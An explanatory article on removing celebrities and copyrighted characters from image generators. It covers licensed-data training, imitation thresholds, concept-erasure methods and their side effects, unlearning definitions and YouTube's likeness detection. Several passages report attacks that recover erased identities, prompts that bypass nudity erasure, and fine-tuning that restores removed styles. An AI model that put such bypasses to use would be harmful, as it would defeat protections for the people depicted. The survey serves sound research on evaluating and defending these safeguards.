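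Deduplication leaves pictures of costumes and toys in the training data. The most radical option is to train only on pictures with suitable licences, but a photographer can license only the photograph, not the character or the likeness of the person in it. A holiday picture of a child hugging Mickey Mouse at Disney World can carry a valid open licence even though neither Disney nor the child agreed to it.

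### How CommonCanvas was built

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) started with a list of 100 million photographs and other media files on the photo-sharing site Flickr, all under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. They downloaded the pictures again at high resolution and excluded those whose licences forbid derivative works. This left about 67 million pictures, including 26 million licensed for commercial use.

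Fewer than a third of these photographs had any accompanying text, often just a title or a web address, so the researchers used BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, to write new captions for all of them. These captions can leave out names. In the paper's example, BLIP-2 describes a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears. Given that caption as a prompt, CommonCanvas draws a dog that fits the description but doesn't look like Snoopy.

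The researchers trained the denoising network on these pictures and captions but used an existing text encoder, OpenCLIP. That encoder had been trained on LAION's web data to match text with pictures, so one component of CommonCanvas had learned from unlicensed pictures.

### The characters it draws

Bogen and colleagues published a picture that CommonCanvas made from the prompt "Mickey Mouse", and judged that such pictures could be substantially similar to the character, which is the usual test for infringement. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, then tested CommonCanvas-XL-C, a large version trained on the commercially usable pictures. It produced recognisable pictures of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. SpongeBob, for example, has his yellow skin, two front teeth and white shirt with a tie.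 Most of the prompts were just the character's name, sometimes with a few words such as "full body". Both papers use the example to argue about what it should mean for a model to have "unlearned" something.

These examples are very selective. Alkhatib and colleagues show two pictures per character and don't say how many others they generated. They set the random seed, the number that determines the initial noise, separately for almost every picture. They also use a guidance weight between 10 and 20, well above the common 7.5, and a higher weight strengthens the influence of the name. If, hypothetically, Darth Vader appeared in only 5 per cent of attempts, someone who tried 20 seeds would still have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one picture of him ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). The examples show that the model can draw these characters, but neither paper measures how often it does.

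A small version of CommonCanvas produced neither Elsa nor *The Lion King* when Gokaslan and colleagues prompted it for them, while Stable Diffusion 2 produced a recognisable Elsa. But they report that suggestive prompts such as "ice princess" or "a teenage wizard with round glasses" can lead to lookalikes of famous characters, though CommonCanvas's images resembled the originals less than Stable Diffusion 2's did.

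### Why it draws them

The simplest explanation is that people photograph merchandise and costumes. Alkhatib and colleagues state that the collection contains no copyrighted imagery of the Marvel, Disney and Lucasfilm characters, but they print one training picture of each character next to the generated pictures. Their statement is consistent with those training pictures only if "copyrighted imagery" means official artwork. The training pictures of SpongeBob and Iron Man have censor bars, presumably because each shows a real person.

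Photographs alone don't explain how the model learned to link Spider-Man's name to his costume. If BLIP-2 wrote "a man in a red and blue suit", the model may have got the link from OpenCLIP, whose web data included both the name and pictures of him. BLIP-2 may also have written the name into some captions, since the Snoopy example shows only that it sometimes leaves names out. This would be easy to check, because Gokaslan and colleagues released the captions. Outsiders can rarely check commercial models this way; a court had to order Midjourney to disclose its training data.

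Alkhatib and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the model plausibly generalises from pictures containing some of a character's features. SpongeBob, for example, consists of a few simple shapes and colours that all occur elsewhere. This is consistent with the lookalikes that suggestive prompts produce. All three explanations could be true together, because the model could learn the costume from photographs, get the name from the encoder and fill in the missing details from other pictures.

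The small CommonCanvas model's failure to draw Elsa is a hint that the photographs matter most, since OpenCLIP had very probably learned her name. The Flickr pictures are from about 2014 or earlier, and *Frozen* came out in late 2013, so few of them can show Elsa dolls or costumes. Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse had been on toys for decades. The characters of *The Lion King* had too, though not for quite as long, and the model still failed on them (but "the lion king" could also just mean a lion with a crown). Alkhatib and colleagues also used a larger model, which may be better at drawing characters.

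Neither paper separates the three explanations, but the design of *Opt-In Art* suggests a way to do so. To keep visual knowledge of art from entering through the text encoder, Ren and colleagues replaced the usual CLIP encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text. They studied painting styles, not characters. Applying their method to CommonCanvas would require four models, one for each combination of training data (with or without the photographs of Spider-Man) and text encoder (OpenCLIP or BERT). If the model with neither the photographs nor OpenCLIP still drew him, only generalisation from other pictures, or photographs that the filter had missed, could explain it. Each of the four would need several training runs because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, two models trained on the same data can produce quite different pictures.

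### The imitation threshold

Verma and colleagues tried to find out how many pictures of a person or art style a model needs in its training data before it can imitate them. They called this number the imitation threshold. The direct way to measure it is to train many models on different numbers of pictures, which they estimated would cost about $10 million for a single subject with 100,000 pictures. They used existing Stable Diffusion models instead:

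1. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles, some common in the training data and others rare.
2. They estimated how many training pictures showed each one, using captions to find candidates and an embedding model to confirm them.
3. They generated 1,000 pictures for each name, using five prompts and 200 random seeds.
4. They measured the average similarity between the embeddings of the generated pictures and those of the training pictures.
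5. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a statistical algorithm to find the first point at which the average similarity jumped.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The 2024 paper summarises these results as a range of 200 to 600 pictures, although two of its thresholds for art styles are clearly below 200. The journal version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, 2025), gives a range of 200 to 700.

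The method assumes that if the training data contained only 300 pictures of a heavily photographed person, the model would draw them as well as it draws someone who has 300 pictures now. It also counts all pictures equally, though some are more useful than others. The collection had 706 pictures of the American television personality Cacee Cobb, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them and the model drew her badly. Politicians appeared alone about twice as often as celebrities, which may be why their threshold is lower. When 15 people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgements of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold in 82.5 per cent of cases. The threshold is therefore a rough average for a particular model and kind of subject, so developers can't treat it as a safe limit.

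Verma and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds because it uses a different text encoder, OpenCLIP. All five models in the first series share an encoder and had nearly the same threshold for politicians. This is some evidence that the encoder matters, but version 2.1 was also trained on different data.

The study didn't cover characters, and its figures apply only to the original training. Ren and colleagues later took their model, which had been trained on almost no art, and trained it further on just 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In a comparison of styles, 76 per cent of raters preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name alone. Anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can therefore put back much of what a filter has removed.

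### A filter that catches 99 per cent

As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that a collection has 2 billion pictures and a character appears in 20,000 of them, or one in every 100,000. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those 20,000 would leave 200, which is at the lower end of the published range for the imitation threshold. At 94 per cent, the best rate that Creţu and colleagues found for children, 1,200 would remain. If the filter also wrongly removes one in a thousand of the other pictures, the developer loses about 2 million harmless pictures to remove fewer than 20,000 that show the character.

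A caption filter removes the pictures that name the character, so the remaining 200 probably teach the model less about the name than a random sample of 200 would. But a pretrained encoder may still connect the name to those pictures.

At the same rate of one in 100,000, the 26 million commercially usable pictures used to train CommonCanvas-XL-C would include about 260 of the character without any filter. That is almost as few as the 99 per cent filter would leave in LAION, because the collection is so much smaller.

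### Where filtering helps, and its cost

Filtering is more promising for people who are rarely photographed. Verma and colleagues found that generated faces of people with few training pictures had almost no similarity to the real ones. The Sony benchmark suggested that descriptions rarely produce a particular face either. CommonCanvas drew some well-known public figures but was worse at individual people than Stable Diffusion 2, which Gokaslan and colleagues note may be desirable for privacy. A private person with a dozen pictures in the training data is probably fairly safe from someone who types their name, but not from someone who uploads their photograph.

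Filtering also works against exact copies, because finding every copy of a known film poster is far easier than finding every toy and costume based on the film.

Training on licensed data reduced CommonCanvas's general quality surprisingly little. Human raters preferred the small versions to Stable Diffusion 2 in 37 to 38 per cent of comparisons, and had no significant preference between Stable Diffusion 2 and the largest version in the study. In an automatic evaluation, the models did worse on faces, general photography and paintings. Gokaslan and colleagues attribute some of this to the synthetic captions, so licensing isn't the only cause.

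Removing a whole category does more damage. Creţu and colleagues found that models trained without most pictures of children had trouble drawing playgrounds, and had trouble drawing young women when the prompt said "woman" or "mother". An earlier model trained without pictures of people could not draw anybody, which protected every likeness but made the model useless to most customers. To keep a model from drawing something too close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to remove pictures of other cartoon mice, including ones that infringe nobody's copyright.

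## Erasing celebrities and characters from a trained model

Leaving pictures out of the training data is expensive and, as CommonCanvas showed, doesn't reliably stop a model from producing a character. Concept erasure instead changes the weights of a trained model so that a name such as "Tom Hanks" no longer produces the actor. Unlike a prompt filter, this change comes with the model when someone downloads it. But it also blocks lawful uses of Hanks's likeness, such as satire, along with unlawful ones, such as unauthorized advertising.

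### Two early methods

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It needs no pictures of Hanks, because it uses what the model already knows about him. *CRCE* (2025), a later paper on erasure, describes ESD as a model teaching a copy of itself. One copy stays frozen and training changes the other:

1. The program gives a noisy canvas to the frozen copy twice, once with the prompt "Tom Hanks" and once with an empty prompt.
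2. The difference between the two noise estimates is the influence of the name. The program reverses this difference and adds it to the estimate for the empty prompt, which gives the target.
3. The trainable copy gets the same canvas and the name. The program adjusts its weights to bring its estimate closer to the target.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full formula. With the noise level left out of the notation, ESD minimises the average of

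$$\left\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(x, c) - \big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x)]\big) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the canvas, $c$ the name, $\theta^*$ the frozen weights and $\theta$ the trainable ones. The number $\eta$ sets how far the model should move away from Hanks.

Suppose the frozen copy's estimate for one point on the canvas is 0.2 without the name and 0.3 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If a user later asks for Hanks with a guidance weight of 7, and the estimate for the empty prompt hasn't changed, the program computes 0.2 + 7 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.5, where the original model would have given 0.9. Guidance now exaggerates the move away from Hanks's features instead of the features themselves.

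ESD doesn't specify who should replace Hanks, and sometimes no person appears. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a face in only 66 to 74 per cent of the images that ESD models generated from erased celebrities' names. Developers can also choose which weights to train. Training only the cross-attention layers, where the network takes in the prompt, ties the erasure to the name. Developers usually train the other layers instead to erase nudity, which should disappear regardless of the prompt.

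*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), from the same group, replaces the training with a calculation. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix turns the embedding of a word into a key, which helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect. Another matrix turns it into a value, which carries what the word contributes. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new matrices, so that "Tom Hanks" produces the keys and values that, say, "a man" used to produce. For a matrix $W$, it minimises

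$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2 .$$

The set $E$ contains the names to erase, with embeddings $c_i$ and desired outputs $v_i^*$. The set $P$ contains the concepts that should keep their old outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, as long as the second bracket has an inverse:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

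According to Farashah and colleagues, this takes about two seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for ESD.

A toy example shows how the edit can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "a man" at (1, 0), Hanks at (1, 1) and Tom Cruise at (1, −1), and the matrix has a single row, (2, 3). It gives 2 for "a man", 5 for Hanks and −1 for Cruise. To turn Hanks into "a man" while keeping "a man" at 2, UCE changes the row to (2, 0). Hanks now gives 2, but so does Cruise, who wasn't on the list of concepts to preserve. If the developer adds him, no matrix can produce all three target values. The best compromise is (1, 1.5), which gives 2.5 for Hanks, 1 for "a man" and −0.5 for Cruise, so all three miss their targets. Real embeddings are far longer, which leaves much more room to edit one person without changing others, but preserving people who share features with the target still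 depends on someone having listed them.

Other methods differ mainly in what they replace the erased person with. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, tested one called MACE, which mapped "Leonardo DiCaprio" to "person".

### Ten celebrities, many phrasings

ESD and UCE both treat a person as a name. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that this is too narrow, since "the first Black U.S. president" also identifies Barack Obama. Their Diversified Unlearning is an add-on for existing methods. Where ESD would erase "a photo of Henry Cavill", the add-on also erases phrases describing the British actor waving, smiling and so on, and pairs each with a neutral version such as "a man waving". Erasing whole sentences with UCE can badly damage the model, so there the add-on instead mixes a tiny amount of such context into the name's embedding.

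The researchers erased ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 20 phrasings per person, or five for UCE. They generated 2,000 pictures of the erased celebrities and used 1,500 prompts for 15 other celebrities. A vision-language model rated each picture's resemblance to the person from 0 to 4, and the table gives these ratings as percentages. AP, AGE and ACE are newer weight-editing methods.

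| Method | Erased people, name only | Erased people, many phrasings | Other people, name only | Other people, many phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

The extra phrasings made the erased people less recognisable with every method. Pham and colleagues also report that the phrasings consistently helped preserve other people, but by this measure they did so for only three of the five methods. UCE damaged the model's depictions of other people more with the extra phrasings than without them.

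Some methods also severely damaged the likenesses of celebrities they were not asked to erase. The table has no score for the unedited model, but it must be able to reach roughly the 77 per cent that ACE preserved. ESD and UCE in their original forms therefore removed more than half of the resemblance for the 15 other celebrities. AGE left those celebrities less recognisable than the people it was supposed to erase. AGE's two scores of 12.6 are identical to the second decimal, which could be a copying error. ACE preserved the other celebrities' likenesses but left the most resemblance to the people it was supposed to erase.

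In another experiment, the researchers erased only Mario. Ten other characters kept scores between 71 and 95 per cent, which looks much better than the celebrity result, but erasing one subject is easier than erasing ten. More worryingly, erasure was less effective when prompts described Mario without naming him. With AP, his score was 38 per cent on these prompts, compared with 13 per cent in the test as a whole. The extra phrasings lowered the 38 per cent only to 34, which isn't surprising, because phrasings such as "Mario waving" still contain his name.

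### Why one face disturbs another

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, looked more closely at how erasing one person affects a model's pictures of others. They removed Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and measured how much its pictures of Anne Hathaway and Tom Cruise changed. For this they used FID, which is zero when two sets of pictures have the same overall statistics and grows as they differ more. To measure erasure, they used the image-and-text model CLIP to score how well pictures of the erased person still matched the name. Before any erasure, this score was 30.8 for Lee and 27.7 for Monroe.

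| Method | Match with "Bruce Lee" | Change in four other faces | Match with "Marilyn Monroe" | Change in four other faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 24.7 | 82–103 | 25.9 | 87–113 |
| MACE | 25.0 | 69–75 | 19.5 | 71–76 |
| SPM | 27.8 | 8–29 | 21.9 | 19–33 |
| AdaVD | 20.7 | 5–13 | 19.9 | 4–9 |
| CARE | 18.4 | 3–6 | 17.7 | 4–6 |

MACE and SPM train small add-on modules for each concept. AdaVD and CARE leave the weights unchanged and correct the values in the cross-attention layers while the model runs. Upman and colleagues, who developed CARE, ran only that method themselves and took the results for the other methods from the AdaVD paper.

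With MACE, removing Lee changed the pictures of all four other people by nearly the same amount. Removing the cartoon dog Snoopy did more selective damage. Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob changed by 112 to 118 and Pikachu by 82, but "legislator" changed by only 66 and "dog" by 43. This is probably because the model represents all faces with one set of features. It has learned from millions of people how eyes, skin and jaws vary, and a celebrity's name selects a particular combination. All faces would then be similar to Lee's, while a photograph of a dog has less in common with Snoopy than SpongeBob does. However, the celebrity test included no subject without a face, so it can't show whether the damage stops at faces.

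CARE tries to separate Lee from what he shares with everyone else. AdaVD takes the value vector $t$ for "Bruce Lee" and subtracts whatever points in that direction from the values of the user's prompt. But $t$ also contains the general features of a face. CARE therefore collects the value vectors of a few concepts to keep (six by default) as the rows of a matrix $B$, and subtracts along a different direction:

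$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M} B^{\top} B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t,$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts to keep and $\gamma$ is a small constant. Imagine that the first number of each vector stands for faces in general and the second for Lee in particular, so that $t = (1, 1)$. If the people to keep are all at (1, 0) and $\gamma = 0.2$, the direction becomes (0.83, 5), which is almost purely Lee. Subtracting fully along $t$ would reduce the face component of a bystander at (1, 0) from 1 to 0.5. Subtracting along $d$ leaves it at 0.97.

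This works less well when $B$ contains lookalikes, because protecting people who resemble Lee also protects some of his likeness. The match with his name was 22.9 when $B$ contained concepts related to him, compared with 17.2 when it contained concepts chosen to be distinct from him.

FID is a poor measure of whether pictures of Hathaway still look like her. After MACE had removed Lee, CLIP matched Hathaway's pictures to her name as well as before, although their FID was 75. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of measure can change which method scores better. They removed eight celebrities, one at a time, and gave each method a net score for changing the target without changing similar people or generic scenes. ESD scored higher than UCE (0.26 against 0.20) when CLIP measured the whole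 picture, but much lower (0.14 against 0.54) when the measure came from a face recogniser.

Shivam and colleagues also compared the vectors for celebrities' names in the model's text encoder, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The actresses Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman scored 0.51, the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi 0.46, and Obama and Joe Biden 0.39. Obama and Biden don't look alike, so facial resemblance can't fully explain these scores. Their names appear in similar captions, and an edit to one name can affect the other before image generation begins.

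### Models that take a face instead of a name

Some generators have no name to remap. Arc2Face, which is built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, takes 512 numbers that a face recogniser computes from a photograph and draws new pictures of that person. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted ESD to this model. In ESD the starting point for the target is the estimate for an empty prompt, but in Arc2Face even that produces a generic face. They use another person, the anchor, instead:

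$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x, c_a) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x, c_f) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x, c_a)],$$

where $c_f$ is the face to forget and $c_a$ the anchor's. Training pushes the model's estimate for $c_f$ towards this target. A second term keeps its estimates for other faces close to those of the frozen model. The anchor has to be moderately different from the target, because a very similar face barely changes anything and a very different one makes the pictures worse.

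The researchers erased each of 50 people separately from the original Arc2Face model. A face recogniser's similarity score between the generated pictures and the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31. For other people, the score fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. UCE reduced the erased person's score only to 0.59. WID, an earlier method for erasing identities, reduced it to 0.32 but also reduced the score for other people to 0.44.

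A smaller experiment with ten targets gives the most direct evidence that identities share a representation. Without the loss term that protects other faces, training the model to turn a target into the anchor began to turn everyone else into the anchor too. The other faces' similarity to themselves fell to 0.23, while their similarity to the anchor rose to 0.40.

This is one of the few erasure methods that could help when a user uploads a photograph. It was tested on photographs of the target that weren't used for the erasure, so it doesn't depend on recognising a particular picture. But the developer needs about ten photographs of each person who wants to be erased. The anchor is also a real person, represented by the average of their photographs in a collection of celebrity pictures. A request for someone who objected then produces someone who resembles the anchor, who may not have agreed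 either.

### One, five and ten identities

Farashah and colleagues changed only the text encoder. For each celebrity, a language model wrote ten prompts containing the name and five neutral versions of each that left the celebrity out. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from their embeddings, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of the neutral prompts close to the originals. The rest of the model should then receive no sign that the user asked for Angelina Jolie, for example. This training took about five seconds in their timing comparison.

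Researchers erased one, five and ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran a celebrity recogniser on 250 pictures generated for the erased names and 2,500 for 100 other celebrities. In all three tests, it recognised the erased celebrities in fewer than 1 per cent of their pictures. It recognised the other celebrities in 89.8 per cent of pictures from the unedited model, 89.7 per cent after one erasure and 82.6 per cent after ten. At least 96.8 per cent of the pictures for erased names still contained a face, so the low recognition rate wasn't merely due to the model failing to draw people.

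A rival method, GLoCE, adds a small module for each erased person and activates it only when needed. The recogniser identified the other celebrities about as often as before, but it still identified the erased people 5.2 per cent of the time, whether five or ten had been erased. GLoCE also makes generation about 20 per cent slower.

Researchers have since recovered people's identities from models that had supposedly erased them. Farashah and colleagues tested this with ten erased celebrities and simulated attackers who could inspect the weights but not change them. In the harder of two tests, the attackers recovered the identities in 92 per cent of attempts for ESD, 76 per cent for UCE, 38 per cent for GLoCE and 4 per cent for TEA. Two other methods that edit the text encoder scored 6 per cent each, but the test used only 50 pictures per method, so TEA's lead over them is a single picture.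 Its lead over ESD and UCE is far too large to be chance.

### What should count as erased

These experiments judge a model by its pictures. Much research on machine unlearning, the wider field of removing things from trained models, aims for something else: the edited model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. The usual definition compares the probabilities that the two procedures produce a model in any given set $T$:

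$$P(\text{edited} \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\text{retrained} \in T) + \delta,$$

and the same with the two swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody can tell the procedures apart by looking at the resulting models. For someone who objects to the use of their photographs, this is an attractive goal. It also avoids the question of when a picture looks enough like them.

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that it's the wrong goal, for three reasons:

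- Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. When they flipped the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, changing the weights by at most 2 per cent overall, accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points.
- A company could fake the proof. Under certain mathematical assumptions, it can construct a training record that leaves out someone's data but contains exactly the same weight updates as one that used them.
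- The retrained model may still produce the unwanted picture, as CommonCanvas does with SpongeBob.

The argument about weights applies most strongly to methods that only approximate retraining, because a model that exactly matched a retrained one would behave the same way. An exact match would still have the SpongeBob problem.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper and colleagues, had already used such examples to warn policymakers against expecting too much from unlearning. A company could comply fully with an order to delete its pictures of Spider-Man and still have a model that draws him. This would be a poor result for a film studio, but deletion might satisfy a person whose complaint is that the company used their family photographs.

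Alkhatib and colleagues propose to define unlearning by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $a = 1$ if the output is admissible and 0 if it isn't. The model must then satisfy

$$P_{\text{retain}}(a = 1) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{forget}}(a = 0) \ge \beta,$$

where the probabilities are over requests for things to keep and things to forget. For an image generator, "admissible" has to mean that the picture shows the person requested. If it meant "harmless", as some of the paper's examples suggest, the second condition would demand harmful pictures.

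With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.99$, at least 90 per cent of requests for other people must succeed and at most 1 per cent of requests for Hanks may produce him. The developer can use any method to achieve this, including changing the weights, applying corrections at run time or filtering outputs. The definition would still allow up to 10,000 pictures of Hanks per million requests for him.

With ten names erased by TEA, the model drew other people recognisably in 82.6 per cent of cases, so $\alpha$ is about 0.17, although even the unedited model's $\alpha$ would be 0.10. Fewer than 1 per cent of 250 pictures had recognised faces, which means at most two failures. The test used only five prompt templates, so its 250 prompts aren't a random sample of what users type. If they were, two failures would support a guarantee of about 97.5 per cent for $\beta$, at 95 per cent confidence.

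Alkhatib and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. One is that a promise about outputs may not satisfy data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR, which regulate the processing of personal data. They reply that people also want unlearning for other reasons, and that separate research on weights should address where a model's knowledge came from. This is fair, but it means their definition doesn't replace the older goal for people who object to the use of their data.

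Another objection is that someone must decide in advance how to grade outputs, while retraining works for any kind of harm. Defenders of grading reply that retraining only seems universal, and that an explicit grading rule at least shows which harm the developer has tested for. With likenesses, the rule itself is a weak point, because a guarantee covers only what the grader recognises, and the detectors in the Sony benchmark and earlier studies made many mistakes.

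The most serious objection is that a guarantee holds only for requests like those in the test. Alkhatib and colleagues accept this and point to statistical methods for handling requests that differ from the test. Those methods may cope with gradual changes in what users ask for, but an attacker deliberately searches for requests that the test missed. GLoCE's failure rate rose from 5.2 per cent on ordinary prompts to 38 per cent under attack, so a developer who had certified the lower figure would have been right about ordinary users but would have greatly understated the failure rate under attack.

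### Thousands of names, new faces and open weights

None of the 2026 experiments described here erased more than ten people at once. MACE can erase up to 100 concepts, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). A developer who wanted to respect every objection would probably need to erase thousands.

Interference between edits is a larger obstacle than computing time. Upman and colleagues list about nine minutes for erasing ten concepts with MACE, which would come to about six days for 10,000 if the time grew in proportion. SPM took 20 hours for ten. Interference limits UCE because the text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so an edited matrix can in general satisfy at most 768 independent demands exactly. Every name to erase or preserve uses up some of that capacity, and beyond the limit UCE has to compromise, as it did with Hanks and Cruise.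 Methods that train the whole text encoder don't have this exact limit, but TEA's loss of seven percentage points between one and ten names suggests that they may also get worse as names are added. That result doesn't establish what would happen with a thousand names, because the loss could level off or get worse.

New celebrities don't need to be erased at first, because a model can't draw someone from their name if they became famous after its training. The next model will have been trained on their pictures, and the developer must then repeat every erasure on the new weights. People already in the training data may also object later, which requires editing a model that has already been edited. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues leave such sequences of erasures to future work. Updating a model also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

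It's also unclear how well the results carry over to current generators. Nearly all the celebrity experiments here used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in August 2022, and Arc2Face is based on its close successor. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) shows examples of erased celebrities and characters on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, but its main measurements cover nudity, art styles and objects. Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 only for nudity and art styles. Prompts designed to bypass the nudity erasure succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time on that model, against 1.1 per cent on version 1.4, even though the newer model was less prone to nudity before the erasure. MACE doesn't work on models that build pictures piece by piece instead of removing noise.

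For open-weight models, the hardest test is whether an erasure survives further training by users. Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude this, so TEA's 4 per cent applies only to attackers who leave the weights unchanged. Results with art styles are discouraging, since training on a few dozen paintings restored what Ren and colleagues had filtered out. Methods that act while the model runs offer even less protection here. Shivam and colleagues say theirs is meant for services that run the model themselves and doesn't resist tampering by users who control the code.

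## YouTube's likeness detection and the problem of lookalikes

Erasing Tom Hanks from one model doesn't stop people from making fakes with another model or a retrained copy of the same one. A video platform can instead look for his face in uploaded videos, whichever generator made them. Google's YouTube runs the best-known system of this kind, which it developed with the talent agency CAA. The system could have helped Hanks in February 2025, when, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*, an AI-generated advertisement featuring him was running on YouTube.

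### From selfie to removal request

The system looks only for people who sign up. According to YouTube's help page, they must be over 18 and own or manage a channel. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) announced an exception for celebrities, who no longer need a channel. Applicants submit a government-issued ID and record a short video of their face, and the identity check can take up to five days. From the video and from pictures in the person's own uploads, YouTube computes a template, a mathematical description of the face. The rest works as follows:

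1. YouTube scans each newly uploaded video once, looking for faces that match a template and seem to be altered or made with AI.
2. The enrolled person gets a list of possible matches.
3. For each match, they can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online.
4. YouTube decides on the privacy requests. Its reviewers may see a still from the person's face video to help them recognise the person.

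A match doesn't guarantee removal. According to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*, YouTube considers whether the video looks realistic, whether viewers are told that it is synthetic, whether it is parody or satire, and whether the person is uniquely identifiable. It also considers whether the video shows a public figure doing something like committing a crime or endorsing a product.

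YouTube doesn't search older videos, so, as PPC Land points out, people who enrol and see no matches may still appear in fakes uploaded earlier. If Hanks enrolled today, the system would not look for the advertisement from 2025.

*Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) gives dates for most of YouTube's extensions of the system. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that YouTube added voices. The YouTube executive Waleed Diab announced the latest extension in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026).

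| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Pilot with a small group, later including well-known creators such as MrBeast |
| October 2025 | Rollout begins to the Partner Program, whose members earn money from their videos |
| March 2026 | Pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Talent agencies and the celebrities they represent |
| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 and over, in countries where the tool is available |
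| August 2026 | New grounds for disputing likeness claims, which can block a video |
| September 2026 | Voice as an additional signal to make matches more accurate |
| December 2026 | Rollout of a tool for singing voices begins |

Likeness claims matter most to lookalikes because a claim can block a video. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it was not altered or made with AI; or the person doesn't appear in it. A lookalike who filmed themselves could use either of the last two.

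### Few figures on matches, removals or errors

YouTube has published no error rates or counts of matches or removals. In Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (March 2026), the company said only that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal. YouTube vice president Amjad Hanif described most of what the tool found as fairly benign or even good for the creators' business. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* quotes YouTube calling the number of removals "very small".

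A small number of removals could mean that harmful fakes are rare, that the system misses many of them, or that people don't bother to complain. YouTube acknowledges that the system misses some fakes and asks creators to report them. It also warns that the list of detected videos may include genuine footage, such as short clips from a creator's own videos that other channels have uploaded. This suggests that the system is better at recognising a face than at judging whether the footage is real.

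The number of people enrolled is also unknown. MediaPost reported that 4 million creators in the Partner Program were eligible, but that was before YouTube opened the system to other adults, and many eligible people won't have signed up.

### Why Content ID is an easier problem

YouTube compares likeness detection to Content ID, the system it introduced in 2007 to find copyrighted music and video. A record company gives YouTube a recording, and YouTube computes a fingerprint, a compact summary of how the sound changes over time. If part of an upload has nearly the same fingerprint, it almost certainly contains that recording. Recordings by two singers who sound alike have different fingerprints, because their timing and many other details differ.

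A deepfake of Hanks has no original footage to compare it with, so the system has to recognise him in a new video. It has to allow for large differences in his appearance caused by pose, lighting and age, and these may be greater than the differences between him and a man who resembles him.

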